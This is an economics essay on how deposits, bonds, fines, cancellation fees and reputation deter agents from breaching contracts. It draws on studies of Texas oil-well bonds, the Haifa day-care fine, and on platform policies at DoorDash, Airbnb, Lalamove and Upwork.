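In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which the state could spend on cleanup if the firm went out of business. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by comparing firms that had to post bonds at different times. From March 2002, a firm needed a bond to renew its annual license, and its renewal month depended on when it had first applied for one. A firm that renewed in February 2002 could operate without a bond for another year,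 but a similar firm that renewed in March needed one immediately. Firms could not choose their renewal month, so a sudden difference between the two groups is probably due to the bond.

About 10% of firms would have left the industry at renewal anyway, and the bond requirement raised this to about 16%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Most of the additional departures were small firms. The table shows the share of firms that left in each year from March to February, among those already producing before 1997:

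| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bond introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth of producers took in less than about $27,000 a year, so plugging a single well could easily cost them more than a year's revenue. An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), found that the firms that left were also more likely to have poor environmental records.

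Some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have closed soon anyway. Between 1998 and 2001, an average of 8% of the firms in this sample left each year. The rate was 7 percentage points above that average in 2002, then a total of about 7 points below it over the next three years. The bond may therefore have led some firms to leave earlier than they otherwise would have, although rising oil prices could also explain why fewer left later.

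Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% produced almost 5% less once they had a bond. License renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no measurable effect on their output, so the bond was probably responsible. The largest 20% of firms, which account for most of the state's production, did not change their output. Leases, which give a firm the right to operate wells on a piece of land, changed hands unusually often in the two months before a renewal and in the renewal month. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records, so Texas lost little oil by excluding them. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower suggests that this production may have done more harm than good.

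Pollution fell too. Firms that went out of business left about 16 orphan wells a month before the law and about 3 a month after it. The rate at which firms broke the state's rules fell by about 23%. These figures compare the years before and after the law, so they are weaker evidence than the exit figures. But a chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small firms committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules after the change, while large firms committed about as many as before. A general improvement in the industry would probably have reduced violations at large firms too.

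It is hard to say how much of this was deterrence. Among firms that closed, the number of orphan wells per lease fell by about 70%, from 0.08 to 0.025. Exclusion alone could explain this only if the additional 6% of firms that left in the first year would otherwise have caused most of the later abandonment. That is possible, because only firms that close leave orphan wells, and the bond drove out firms that were close to closing. Those firms also left without posting a bond, so the state had no money of theirs to draw on.

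Texas is also better evidence about underwriters than about deposits. Firms could deposit their own assets and get them back after a proper cleanup, but those with few assets typically bought a surety bond instead, at a premium that depended on their finances and safety record. As we saw, if the insurer can't observe how carefully a firm works, such a premium works only by excluding some firms.

### Selling the obligation to someone poorer

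A producer can also avoid paying for cleanup by selling its old wells to a firm that is likely to go bankrupt. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) covers hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

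In these sales, low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. That could be harmless, since a small firm with low costs may keep an old well profitable for longer, but after a sale, wells produced similar amounts and were less likely to be plugged. This makes the Texas result look a little worse, because a well that a small firm sold in 2002 instead of abandoning it may still have become an orphan years later.

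The bonds have not solved the problem. In May 2026 the bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells in Texas was a record $202 million, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026). It might have been higher without the bonds, but the Ford School notes that the guarantees states require are often too low to persuade companies to plug their wells.

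The same thing can happen with other tasks if the agent is allowed to subcontract them. A client that took a $1,900 deposit from the original agent should keep it until the subcontractor has posted one too. Otherwise an agent with money can accept the job and pass the access on to someone with no deposit to lose.

### Performance bonds in federal construction

Bonds cost money, so fewer breaches don't necessarily leave the client better off. American federal agencies require a performance bond, a type of surety bond, on construction contracts above a certain value. In *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) used a change in this threshold to study federal contracts from 2005 to 2015. Contracts of the same value needed a bond at one time but not at another, which allows a fairer comparison than comparing large projects with bonds to small ones without.

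Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. Contractors include the premium in their price, so the government pays for the bond. After premiums, it still saved about 4% of its budget for construction projects, or $40,000 on a $1 million project. On mid-size projects, it saved 16%.

Giuffrida and Rovigatti find evidence that sureties helped both by turning weak firms away and by monitoring the ones they accepted, but they describe it as only suggestive. The ideal test would compare the same contractor's work with and without a bond. If the contractor did equally well both times, the benefit would come from keeping weaker firms out, as Calveras and colleagues' auction model predicts. If it did better with a bond, the surety's monitoring, or the prospect of having to repay the surety, would be changing how it works.

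The results are most reliable for contracts near the threshold, because the rule changed for those contracts. A surety may add less on a very large project, where the agency probably has its own engineers on site.

### Smokers who bet on quitting

Researchers can better separate deterrence from exclusion if they offer deposits to people at random and record who refuses. Scott Halpern and colleagues did this in a 2015 trial of programs to help people quit smoking. Some smokers were offered a reward for quitting, while others were asked to put down their own money and lose it if they kept smoking. Few accepted the deposit, but it worked better than the reward among people who would have accepted either.

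We can't find this out just by comparing the smokers who accepted each offer. People who bet their own money on quitting are probably more determined than people who accept a free reward, so they might have quit anyway. Random assignment avoids this problem because each group starts with about the same share of determined smokers.

To see how, suppose researchers offer nothing to 1,000 smokers, and 50 of them quit. They offer a reward to another 1,000, of whom 800 accept, and 130 of the 1,000 quit. They offer a deposit to a third 1,000, of whom only 100 accept, and 80 of the 1,000 quit. The reward has produced 80 additional quitters from 800 acceptances, or 10 per 100. The deposit has produced 30 from 100. It is three times as effective for the people who accept it, but the reward helps more people overall. (These numbers are invented and are not the trial's results.)

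This calculation assumes that an offer has no effect on people who refuse it. To conclude that a deposit is better for the 100 people who accept one, we also have to assume that a reward would have helped them only as much as it helped everyone else who took it. That is doubtful, because people who are willing to put down a deposit may respond more strongly to any incentive.

Still, a deposit could plausibly work better than a reward of the same size, because most people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy gaining $100, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. The calculations for the $100 job leave out loss aversion, so they may overstate the deposit that a human agent needs.

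Some smokers may refuse a deposit because they don't have the money. *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Anderson, Horn and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial designed around this problem, with 311 smokers in Connecticut on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. One group received the usual care, and the other three could earn financial incentives for two months. Of these three, one was offered only the incentives, one could deposit its earnings after the two months, and one could commit in advance to depositing them. Nobody needed savings to take part. But as with a deposit built up from withheld pay, participants had nothing of their own at stake in the first weeks.

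A promise to quit smoking also differs from a promise to a client. A smoker posts a deposit to protect himself from his own later weakness, so the smokers who need it most also have the most reason to fear losing it. An agent who doesn't intend to steal expects to get the deposit back and earns $40 by taking the job. We therefore expect agents to be more likely than smokers to accept a deposit, at least among those who can afford one. An agent's refusal may also spare the client a theft, whereas a smoker who refuses loses a chance to quit and nobody gains.

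### The day-care fine that made parents later

A charge can also make behavior worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents paid the fine at the end of the month with the regular fee. The centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

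Before the fine, the six centers averaged 8 late pickups each a week. The average was 16 while the fine applied and almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the four centers that never had a fine, the average fell slightly, from 10 to about 8. Most parents were punctual throughout. A center with 34 children has 170 pickups a week, so 19 late ones are 11%.

One possible explanation is that the fine showed parents that the penalty for being late was mild. Their contract gave the closing time but not the consequences of missing it, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the center would expel the child. In Gneezy and Rustichini's game-theoretic model, parents don't know whether the owner is strict enough to expel a child or would only impose a fine, so they are late only occasionally to avoid provoking her. Once she introduces a small fine, they conclude that she is lenient,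 and those who value the extra time at more than 10 shekels come late whenever it suits them. They still think she is lenient after she abolishes the fine, which would explain why the real parents didn't go back to being punctual.

Alternatively, parents may have regarded the teacher's extra time as a favor they shouldn't exploit, and then, once it had a price, as a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini also have to assume that people keep treating something as a commodity even when it becomes free again. They could not rule out either explanation.

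"A Fine Is a Price" accepts that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The fine it studied was flat, so a parent who was already ten minutes late had no financial reason to hurry. The analysis excludes two of the original twelve day-care centers because their records were incomplete, which leaves a small sample from one part of one city.

### Criticism and later studies

Ariel Rubinstein's *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* (2005), which Econlib quotes, uses the day-care study as an example of how readily his fellow economists accept "sexy" results. He cites one who wrongly described the fine as a charge for each minute of lateness. The mistake matters because a charge per minute would have given late parents a reason to hurry.

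Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment, now with managers who had agreed that Rubinstein could call them and ask about it. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), lateness again rose in the six centers with a fine and not in the four without, and it rose further after the fine ended. This time they had data on individual families, and the increase was largest among those that had often been late from the beginning. The study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but a replication by an independent team in another country would be more convincing.

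Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. In January 2013 it began fining parents for late pickups at its 32 after-school centers. Late pickups fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*).

The town charged between €1 and €10 for every quarter of an hour a parent was late, depending on the family's income. Two parents working full-time at the minimum wage paid €12 for an hour, more than either of them earned in an hour. A first delay of up to 15 minutes was free, but if the family was late again that school year, it had to pay for both. The town also warned that it could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, without specifying when, so parents still couldn't be sure that a fine was the worst that could happen. It had not excluded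 any children by the time of the study.

Deschamps and Pénin partly credit the way the town introduced the fine. A working group that included parents spent a year designing it, and the town's announcements stressed the trouble lateness caused staff. Because the town combined higher fines, the threat of exclusion and consultation, we can't tell which made the difference.

The evidence is also weaker than in Haifa. Every center introduced the fine at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Only 11 of the 32 centers had complete records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin extrapolated from those. In these 11, late pickups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, though they rose in three centers. The true fall may have been larger, because staff had less reason to record every delay before the town charged for them.

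The risk for clients is that a small charge can look like permission to leave. In the running example, an agent could earn $30 more by leaving for another job but stays because it gave its word. If the contract lets it withdraw for $20, it may conclude that leaving is acceptable, pay the $20 and gain $10 overall. Drafting the charge as a price, which makes it easier to enforce in English law, could therefore increase abandonment. A deposit that only just covers the client's loss could have the same effect. The client should ask for enough money and avoid suggesting that it will take no other action.

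### Paying before or after the act

People may also respond differently to a charge depending on when they pay it. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) tested this in an online experiment in which participants could take money from another person. Some rounds had no penalty, while in others taking any amount cost a fixed sum, which one group paid beforehand (a "fee") and another paid afterwards (a "fine"). The fee and the fine were equal and all payments were settled at the end, so the only difference was how participants saw the timing.

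The fee significantly reduced the total amount that people took, while the fine had no significant effect on the total. Both led fewer people to take money, and the fee had the larger effect. But under both, those who still took money took more than they did without a penalty.

A penalty can lead people to take more even if they haven't become more selfish. Suppose a participant has 200 points, the other person has 800, and he wants them both to end up with the same number. Without a penalty, he takes 300, which leaves both with 500. With a 100-point penalty for taking, he takes 350, which leaves both with 450. Teixeira allowed for this by comparing rounds in which the participant started with an extra 100 points to cover the penalty, and people still took more.

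The experiment gives some support to charging people early, but its fee was more like the price of a permit to misbehave than a deposit. Participants paid it only if they decided to take money, and they never got it back. Loss aversion could make a deposit a stronger deterrent than Teixeira's fee, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Who does the work of the agents that leave?

The day-care centers in Haifa kept every family, so the change there came entirely from how families behaved, and their behavior got worse. In Texas and in federal construction, where results clearly improved, sureties could also turn firms away or price them out. Neither study shows how much of the improvement would remain if sureties had to accept every firm on equal terms. The smoking trial suggests that deposits do change behavior, but only among the few people who volunteered to risk their own money. The field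 evidence that bonds keep weak agents out is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make the remaining agents more honest.

Exclusion did Texas little harm because larger firms took over most of the production. A client with plenty of applicants also loses little. If 100 agents apply for 20 of the $100 jobs and only 30 can raise the $1,900 deposit, the client can still fill every job, although honest agents among the other 70 lose the chance to earn $40.

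If a client has 100 jobs and one agent for each, requiring a deposit would leave 70 jobs undone. If it required no deposit, and five of the 100 agents each stole $1,000 and finished the job as cover, the client would lose $5,000. It would save $250 of that on average by not paying the thieves it caught, for a net loss of $4,750, or about $68 for each of the 70 jobs that a deposit would have left undone. If a finished job is worth more than $68 above its price, the client is better off without deposits.

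## How do work platforms discipline people who accept jobs and drop them?

Delivery apps need thousands of couriers, many of whom have little money, so a large deposit could easily leave an app with more orders than people to carry them. The American company DoorDash asks for no deposit and removes couriers who drop too many orders. Lalamove, a delivery company founded in Hong Kong, takes small deposits in several places. Rental sites such as Airbnb charge hosts for each booking they cancel.

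### Ten dropped orders in a hundred

DoorDash couriers can decline any offer, but when they accept one, they agree to deliver it. *Dasher Ratings Explained*, published by DoorDash, requires them to complete at least 90% of the last 100 orders they accepted. Orders they couldn't complete for reasons outside their control, such as an emergency, don't count against them. Couriers below 90% pay no fee, but DoorDash may close their accounts or bar them from some kinds of work. Couriers can appeal if DoorDash closes their accounts.

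Under this rule, a courier with a clean record can drop ten orders for better ones before another drop puts the account at risk. Each dropped order stays on the record until the courier has accepted another 100, so someone who takes 25 orders a week and has used up this allowance may have to avoid dropping more for up to four weeks. The rule is lenient toward honest couriers who have occasional trouble, but a dropped order delays the customer just as much when it falls within the allowance.

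DoorDash lets couriers drop some orders, but only before pick-up. Until then the restaurant still has the food and another courier can collect it, while afterwards the courier is holding someone else's property. DoorDash can close an account immediately for theft. It can also close one for misusing the Red Card, a payment card that couriers use to buy what customers have ordered. Losing an account does little to deter a courier who was about to quit.

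### Charging hosts for each cancellation

Airbnb hosts can have a strong reason to cancel a booking, since a concert in town may double the value of their rooms that night. According to an old Airbnb notice, a host's first cancellation in six months was free, and each one after that cost a flat $50, or $100 in the last week before check-in. The blog Travel Off Path (2022) explains how hosts exploited this by listing the same property at two prices and cancelling the cheaper booking if the more expensive one sold. It reports that such duplicate listings made up 41.1% of the scams affecting Airbnb users in 2021, but that figure doesn't measure how many bookings hosts cancelled.

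Under Airbnb's *Host Cancellation Policy* (2023), the fee for a host who cancels is a share of the booking and rises as check-in approaches. Bookabach, a New Zealand site on the rental company Vrbo's platform, has almost the same scale in its *Host Cancellations Policy*. The minimum fee on both sites is $50 or roughly its equivalent.

| When the host cancels | Airbnb | Bookabach |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days before check-in | 10% | 10% |
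| Between 30 days and 48 hours before | 25% | 25% |
| In the last 48 hours | 50% | 50% |
| After check-in | 50% of the nights not stayed | Up to 100% |

Suppose a host has let a house for $1,000 and, three weeks before the guests arrive, someone offers $1,800 for the same dates. Under the old $50 fee, the host would have gained $750 by cancelling. The 25% fee still leaves a gain of $550, and it deters the host only if the new offer is less than $1,250. Airbnb can deter the host more strongly by blocking the listing's calendar for those dates, so that the host can only take the better offer outside Airbnb.

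The rising scale also gives hosts a reason to cancel early, which leaves guests longer to find another place. On a $1,000 booking, a host who gives five weeks' notice pays $100, while one who waits until the last day pays $500. For services and experiences, such as a private chef or a walking tour, Airbnb's *Host Cancellation Policy for Services and Experiences* allows a charge of 20% of the booking value whatever the notice, so cancelling earlier doesn't reduce the charge. A guide who cancels a tour for ten people at $30 each could owe $60.

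A host could try to avoid these fees by persuading the guest to cancel. Airbnb forbids this, and Bookabach treats it as a cancellation by the host. Airbnb can also hold hosts responsible when a guest leaves because the home is grossly different from its description, for example because the advertised pool isn't available.

Airbnb usually takes the fee out of the host's next payout. It refunds the guest in full, but its cancellation policy doesn't give the guest a share of the fee. Airbnb also decides whether to waive the fee. Its *Cancelling a reservation as a host without adverse consequences* includes serious illness and a burst pipe among the valid reasons, and the company may ask for photographs or a doctor's letter. Bookabach gives hosts ten days to request a waiver and suspends the listing for a week if it doesn't approve one in that time.

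Airbnb calls host cancellations rare but doesn't say how rare, so we can't tell from its policy whether the fees work. Bookabach would be a better test case. It applied its fees to properties outside the United States on four dates between April 28 and May 28, 2026, and for now exempts some professional property managers there. Someone with the booking records could compare hosts before and after they faced the fee, much as Boomhower did with bonds in Texas. Because the dates are so close together, the exempt managers might be a more useful comparison group, though professionals probably cancel for different reasons than people who rent out a holiday home.

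### Deposits from couriers and merchants

One of Lalamove's policies requires a deposit of $15 from couriers who deliver on foot, $25 from those who use a motorbike or car, $50 for a van and $70 for a lorry. The vehicle categories suggest that these are Singapore dollars. Couriers pay once, before their first order. Lalamove can use the deposit to cover what they owe the company or its customers, and can deduct from it for breaches of its terms where those terms allow a deduction. Couriers can request a refund when they close their accounts, and the refund takes 20 working days.

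A $25 deposit is too small to deter much theft. Even if Lalamove caught every thief, the deposit would deter theft only of parcels worth up to $25, and a car can carry far more. The deposit can pay for a broken item or a small penalty, and it makes it more expensive to open a new account after a ban.

Drivers can have much more at stake in the app's wallet, where their earnings accumulate. In one market, Lalamove drivers who can't prove they weren't liable for a lost or damaged parcel may forfeit whatever is in the wallet to compensate the customer (Lalamove, 2025). Lalamove's *Delivery Partner Security Deposit Policy* (2025) lets the company take both the deposit and the entire wallet from a driver it removes for breaking its code of ethics. In Brazil, Lalamove can withhold the deposit if it merely suspects fraud.

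The sum a driver can lose therefore depends on when he last withdrew his earnings. A driver with $400 in the wallet risks far more than one who emptied it yesterday, even if both did the same thing. Lalamove also both holds the money and judges the case, so it faces the temptation we saw with landlords. Drivers can request a review through the app, according to Lalamove's *Service Quality*, but the company's own team conducts it.

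In Taiwan, Lalamove charges a non-refundable activation fee instead of a deposit. The two can be equally strong deterrents for drivers who would want to come back after a ban. If they manage to register under a new name, either one costs them $25, because they forfeit a $25 deposit and post another that they can eventually recover, or they pay a $25 activation fee again. But a driver who is about to quit can still lose a deposit, while he has nothing left to lose from a fee he has already paid.

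Deposits from merchants can be more complex. Hema, a Chinese grocery business owned by Alibaba, runs an online marketplace for outside merchants. Under its rules (Hema, 2023), revised in January 2025, new merchants can't trade until they pay a basic deposit, and they lose their place if they don't pay it in full within 15 days. Hema can demand a further "risk deposit" from merchants who ship late, pretend to have shipped or appear to sell counterfeits. It may require a third deposit for a sales promotion.

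Hema uses the deposits to refund and compensate customers and to collect penalties for itself. If a payment leaves the deposit short, Hema can refill it from the merchant's sales revenue. A merchant who leaves has to settle all orders, refunds and disputes, and gets the basic deposit back only after meeting these conditions for three months in a row. This fits the theory quite well, because the deposit grows when a merchant looks riskier and stays locked while customers may still discover problems. A merchant in trouble can therefore face a demand for more money just when sales are falling.

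### Fees to bid and payment in stages

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, charges freelancers to apply for jobs. According to Upwork's *About Connects*, they pay for proposals with tokens called Connects, which cost 15 cents each and expire after a year. The number required varies by job. Freelancers need none to answer a client's invitation or accept a direct offer. Entrepreneur reported that Upwork explained the charge by saying clients felt overwhelmed, with many projects attracting between 50 and 100 proposals.

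Suppose a proposal for the $100 job costs ten Connects, or $1.50. The job leaves an honest freelancer $40 after costs, so bidding is profitable only for those who win at least one job in 26. This discourages people from applying for everything, but it may also discourage capable newcomers, who win less often. An Upwork moderator explained in the forum thread *Withdrawal Proposal Connects* that the company returned Connects only if the client closed the job without hiring or Upwork removed it for breaking the rules. A freelancer could therefore lose the fee even if nobody was hired, because the client had let the posting expire.

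Connects, like any non-refundable fee, can't stop a freelancer from abandoning a job. Freelance sites can use escrow for that. Clients often pay into escrow in stages, called milestones, and the freelancer collects each payment when the client approves that part of the work. Milestones protect freelancers from doing a whole job for a client who then refuses to pay, but they also make it easier for freelancers to leave midway.

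As we saw, an agent halfway through the $100 job would turn down a rival offer worth $50 if the whole payment were still in escrow. A freelancer who has already received $50 for the first half would take the offer, because finishing would bring in another $50 but cost $30, a gain of only $20. To prevent this, the client would have to pay less than $20 for the first half and keep more than $80 for the second. The freelancer would then have spent $30 on the first half to earn less than $20, and would have to finish the job to recover the loss.

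### Withheld pay as a deposit

Pay that workers have earned but not yet received can serve as a deposit, so workers don't need savings. Platforms already hold this money, so they can deduct a charge without suing anyone. A platform that demands cash before the first job may lose recruits, including honest ones who would have got the money back, to a competitor that doesn't.

But this protection depends on how much pay the platform still owes. A courier who earns $100 a day, works six days a week and collects the money on Saturday night has $600 at stake just before collecting it and nothing just afterwards. A courier planning to steal a parcel would therefore lose the least by doing it on Monday morning. If the app pays out every evening, the most it can withhold is $100. Faster payment helps a platform attract workers, especially those short of cash, but it leaves less unpaid money to serve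 as a deposit.

Lalamove (2026) combines the two methods in trial programs that let drivers start work before paying a deposit. The company deducts the deposit once the driver's balance covers it. If the balance is still too small at the end of a grace period, the driver has to pay the rest or stop taking orders. As Akerlof and Katz's model predicts, drivers have little at stake at first. With a deposit of $25, though, this period may last only a day or two, compared with five months in their example.

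Airbnb usually takes its fee out of the host's next payout, which may be for a stay that hasn't happened yet. This works for hosts who intend to keep renting, but a host who is selling the house has no next payout and may not care about losing the account. Refunds have the same weakness when a host cancels during a stay that Airbnb has already paid them for, because Airbnb recovers the full amount from future payouts, according to its page *Your payout if you cancel a guest's reservation*. Airbnb holds something like a deposit only when it hasn't yet paid out money the host has already earned.

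### Why some laws ban deposits from employees

Article 9 of China's Labour Contract Law forbids employers to demand security, such as a deposit, from workers or to collect property from them under any other name. Under Article 84, an employer that breaks this rule must return the money and pay a fine of 500 to 2,000 yuan for each worker. Article 9 also forbids employers to keep workers' identity cards, a practice that can trap people in a job much as a deposit can.

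California is less strict. Section 402 of its Labor Code allows a cash bond if the employer entrusts the worker with property of equal value, or regularly advances goods for the worker to deliver or sell. Section 403 requires the employer to keep the money in a bank account that neither side can draw on alone. New York's Labor Law also restricts deductions from wages, so employers there can't freely build up a deposit from pay.

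These protections are for employees, but DoorDash treats its couriers as independent contractors. California voters approved this status for app-based drivers in 2020, if the companies meet certain conditions. A platform may therefore be able to take a deposit from a contractor that it couldn't take from an employee doing the same work. Courts in many places also look at how much control the company has, so they may treat someone as an employee even if the company calls them a contractor.

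China also treats merchants differently from employees. *Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Online Trading Platform Rules* (2025), which the country's market and internet regulators brought into force in February 2026, allows platforms to take deposits from merchants, but not to use clearly unreasonable ones as disguised fees. Platforms must also keep penalties reasonable and explain how they calculated them. Merchants can appeal, and if software alone handled the appeal, they can insist on a human decision.

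The case for banning deposits is stronger for employees than for merchants. Someone who needs a job urgently may hand over borrowed money to an employer he knows nothing about, and a swindler can advertise jobs just to collect deposits. Even a real employer can use the deposit to stop workers from leaving or complaining. A regulator could deal with much of this by requiring neutral custody of deposits, as California does, but a ban is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to show that the employer took the money.

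A ban on deposits can also harm honest workers if theft is common enough. Suppose some new couriers would each steal a $200 parcel, and the company would always find out but never recover the loss. A $200 deposit would be just enough to remove the incentive to steal, but locking it up for a year would cost each courier $20 at 10% interest. If one recruit in 20 stole, the thefts would cost the company an average of $10 per recruit, less than the deposit would, so a ban would do no harm. If one in five stole, the thefts would cost $40 per recruit, and the deposit would be cheaper. Without it, the company might lower everyone's pay or hire only people with a track record, which would shut out honest newcomers who could have raised the $200.

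## Can the loss of future business replace a deposit?

DoorDash takes no deposit and relies on couriers wanting to keep their accounts. An agent that expects more work has something to lose even if it hasn't put up any money.

In the running example, an agent gains nothing by stealing if it loses at least $1,900 on top of its $100 payment when caught. Suppose the client never rehires an agent it has caught stealing. The agent earns $40 a job after costs. If it couldn't find other work as good, it would have to expect at least 48 more jobs from this client for the threat to replace the deposit (ignoring interest).

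### Why the client has to pay more than the work costs

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines how well customers can enforce a promise when no court will. In its model, if a firm sells one customer poor quality, all customers immediately hear of it and stop buying from the firm for good. Even this threat doesn't prevent cheating if competition has pushed the price down to cost. A firm that only breaks even on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cheats at the first opportunity.

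Customers who want good quality therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". The firm stays honest if its future premiums are worth more today than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

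If the client in the running example could offer the agent one job a week forever, a price of $63.72 would be enough to keep it honest at 10% interest a year. The agent would earn $3.72 a week above its costs, an income worth about $1,936 today. An agent caught stealing would lose this income and the $63.72 payment, or $2,000 in all, and a 50% chance of that loss cancels the gain from theft. Reputation therefore works like a deposit, except that the client bears the weekly expense by paying the $3.72 premium, which is almost the same as the $3.65 a week in interest that an agent would lose on a $1,900 deposit.

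Relying on the loss of future business costs much more than a deposit if the work may end. If there is a 2% chance each week that the client will need no more jobs done, the premium has to be about $42. The $40 in the running example would then be slightly too little, and the agent would steal. This risk does not affect a deposit in the same way, because the agent gets its money back when the work ends, while its good name with that client becomes worthless.

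An agent that knows a job is its last has no future business to lose. If both sides know from the start which job that will be, the client won't trust the agent with it. The agent then has nothing to lose on the job before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first job. Klein and Leffler note that reputation can still work if customers know that firms eventually close but not when, although some customers will then be cheated. A deposit gives the agent something to lose on every job, including the last.

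### How agents earn a reputation

A premium attracts new firms, but they can't win customers by cutting the price, because customers would suspect that a cheaper firm had too little reason to stay honest. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete instead by buying things that would be worth little if the firm had to close, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. A firm loses this money if it cheats, so the spending serves as collateral. Advertising can do the same, because it shows customers that the firm has spent money it can earn back only by staying in business. A restaurant chain can create such collateral by owning the land under a franchisee's restaurant. If the chain ends the contract, the franchisee loses its investment in the building.

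Newcomers can also pay for a reputation by working at a loss. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains that the premium repays sellers for this investment as well as keeping them from lowering their quality. The formula in an earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), is

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)],

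where p is the price, c the cost of making a product of quality q, q₀ the lowest quality allowed and r the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover the quality.

Suppose a seller makes one product a year, a good one costs $60 to make and a shoddy one $20, and the interest rate is 10%. The price of a good one is then $60 + 0.1 × $40 = $64. Buyers assume a newcomer's product is shoddy and pay only $20, so a newcomer that makes a good one loses $40 on its first sale. After that it earns $4 a year above its costs, which at 10% interest is worth the $40 it lost. If buyers took three years to discover the quality, the price would have to be about $13 above cost.

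A legal minimum standard lowers the premium that reputation requires, because a seller who cheats saves less by cutting quality. If the worst product allowed cost $40 to make, the premium would fall from $4 to $2.

In the running example, a newcomer might have to do 48 jobs at cost before it started earning $40 per job. As with Akerlof and Katz's trust funds, the newcomer would have nothing to lose at first, so the client couldn't safely give it access to any money.

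### Coming back under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume a firm that has lost its customers can't start again in the same industry under another name. Online, changing names may take only a few keystrokes. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When members found out she was lying, she left and joined other groups with new stories.

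They model a large community in which strangers meet in pairs and can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what was done under each name, but players can take a new name for free. In every period some players leave, newcomers replace them, and a few players cheat by mistake.

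If names were permanent, players could cheat anyone who had misbehaved in the previous round, and almost everyone would cooperate. When new names are free, a player can cheat, change his name and pass for a newcomer. The community therefore has to treat newcomers worse than established members. Newcomers cooperate while established members cheat them often enough to make starting again under a new name unattractive, an arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues".

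This protects cooperation but wastes some of its benefits. When an established member cheats a newcomer, he gains 1 more than he would by cooperating, but the newcomer loses 2. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, the average payoff is about 5% lower than with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where mistakes are rare but never disappear. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated, for example, would help little, because with enough players somebody cheats by mistake in almost every period.

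Honest newcomers bear this burden too, since nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick give the example of people who traded cards for the game *Magic* online. A trader without a reputation had to send his card first and hope to get one in return.

A fee for each new name can replace these dues. As with Lalamove's activation fee, an honest agent pays once, while a cheat pays every time it starts over. But people value money differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten periods on average, and a given sum matters a hundred times as much to the poor as to the rich. A player gains 1 by cheating once and changing names, so a fee of less than 100 won't stop a rich player. A poor player gains only about 10 from his whole stay and would never pay that much.

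A forfeitable deposit would cost honest newcomers less, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a central authority would then have to decide who misbehaved.

They prefer to give each person a single pseudonym per community. An intermediary would check who the applicant was and certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a sealed envelope and have carbon paper copy the signature onto the page inside. People could still use other names, but nobody would trust those names. Everyone, rich or poor, could then start with a clean record and keep their identity private. This works only if the intermediary can tell whether two applicants are the same person, which is harder when one owner can run any number of software agents.

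### A good reputation can make theft more tempting

In the running example, the agent has access to $1,000 regardless of its reputation. But clients usually entrust more to agents with better reputations, which increases both what those agents can earn honestly and what they can steal.

*Tempting the Agent* models this trade-off. The agent has a rating and a track record behind it, and together they determine its volume v, the value of the business that clients entrust to it in each period. A perfect rating from three clients attracts less business than the same rating from 3,000. If the agent cheats, it gets

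(θ − kS)v − kR

in that period. Here θ is the share of the volume it can take, kS is its deposit as a share of volume, which it forfeits, and kR is the cost of starting again. If it works honestly, it gets

fv − a·kS·v − c(q),

where f is its fee as a share of volume, a is the cost of locking up each dollar of deposit for one period, and c(q) is the cost of providing quality q.

To find the deposit that removes the temptation in a single period, we can leave out c(q), since an agent could save this cost for one period by doing honest but poor work. Cheating then pays better if

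[θ − f − (1 − a)kS]v > kR.

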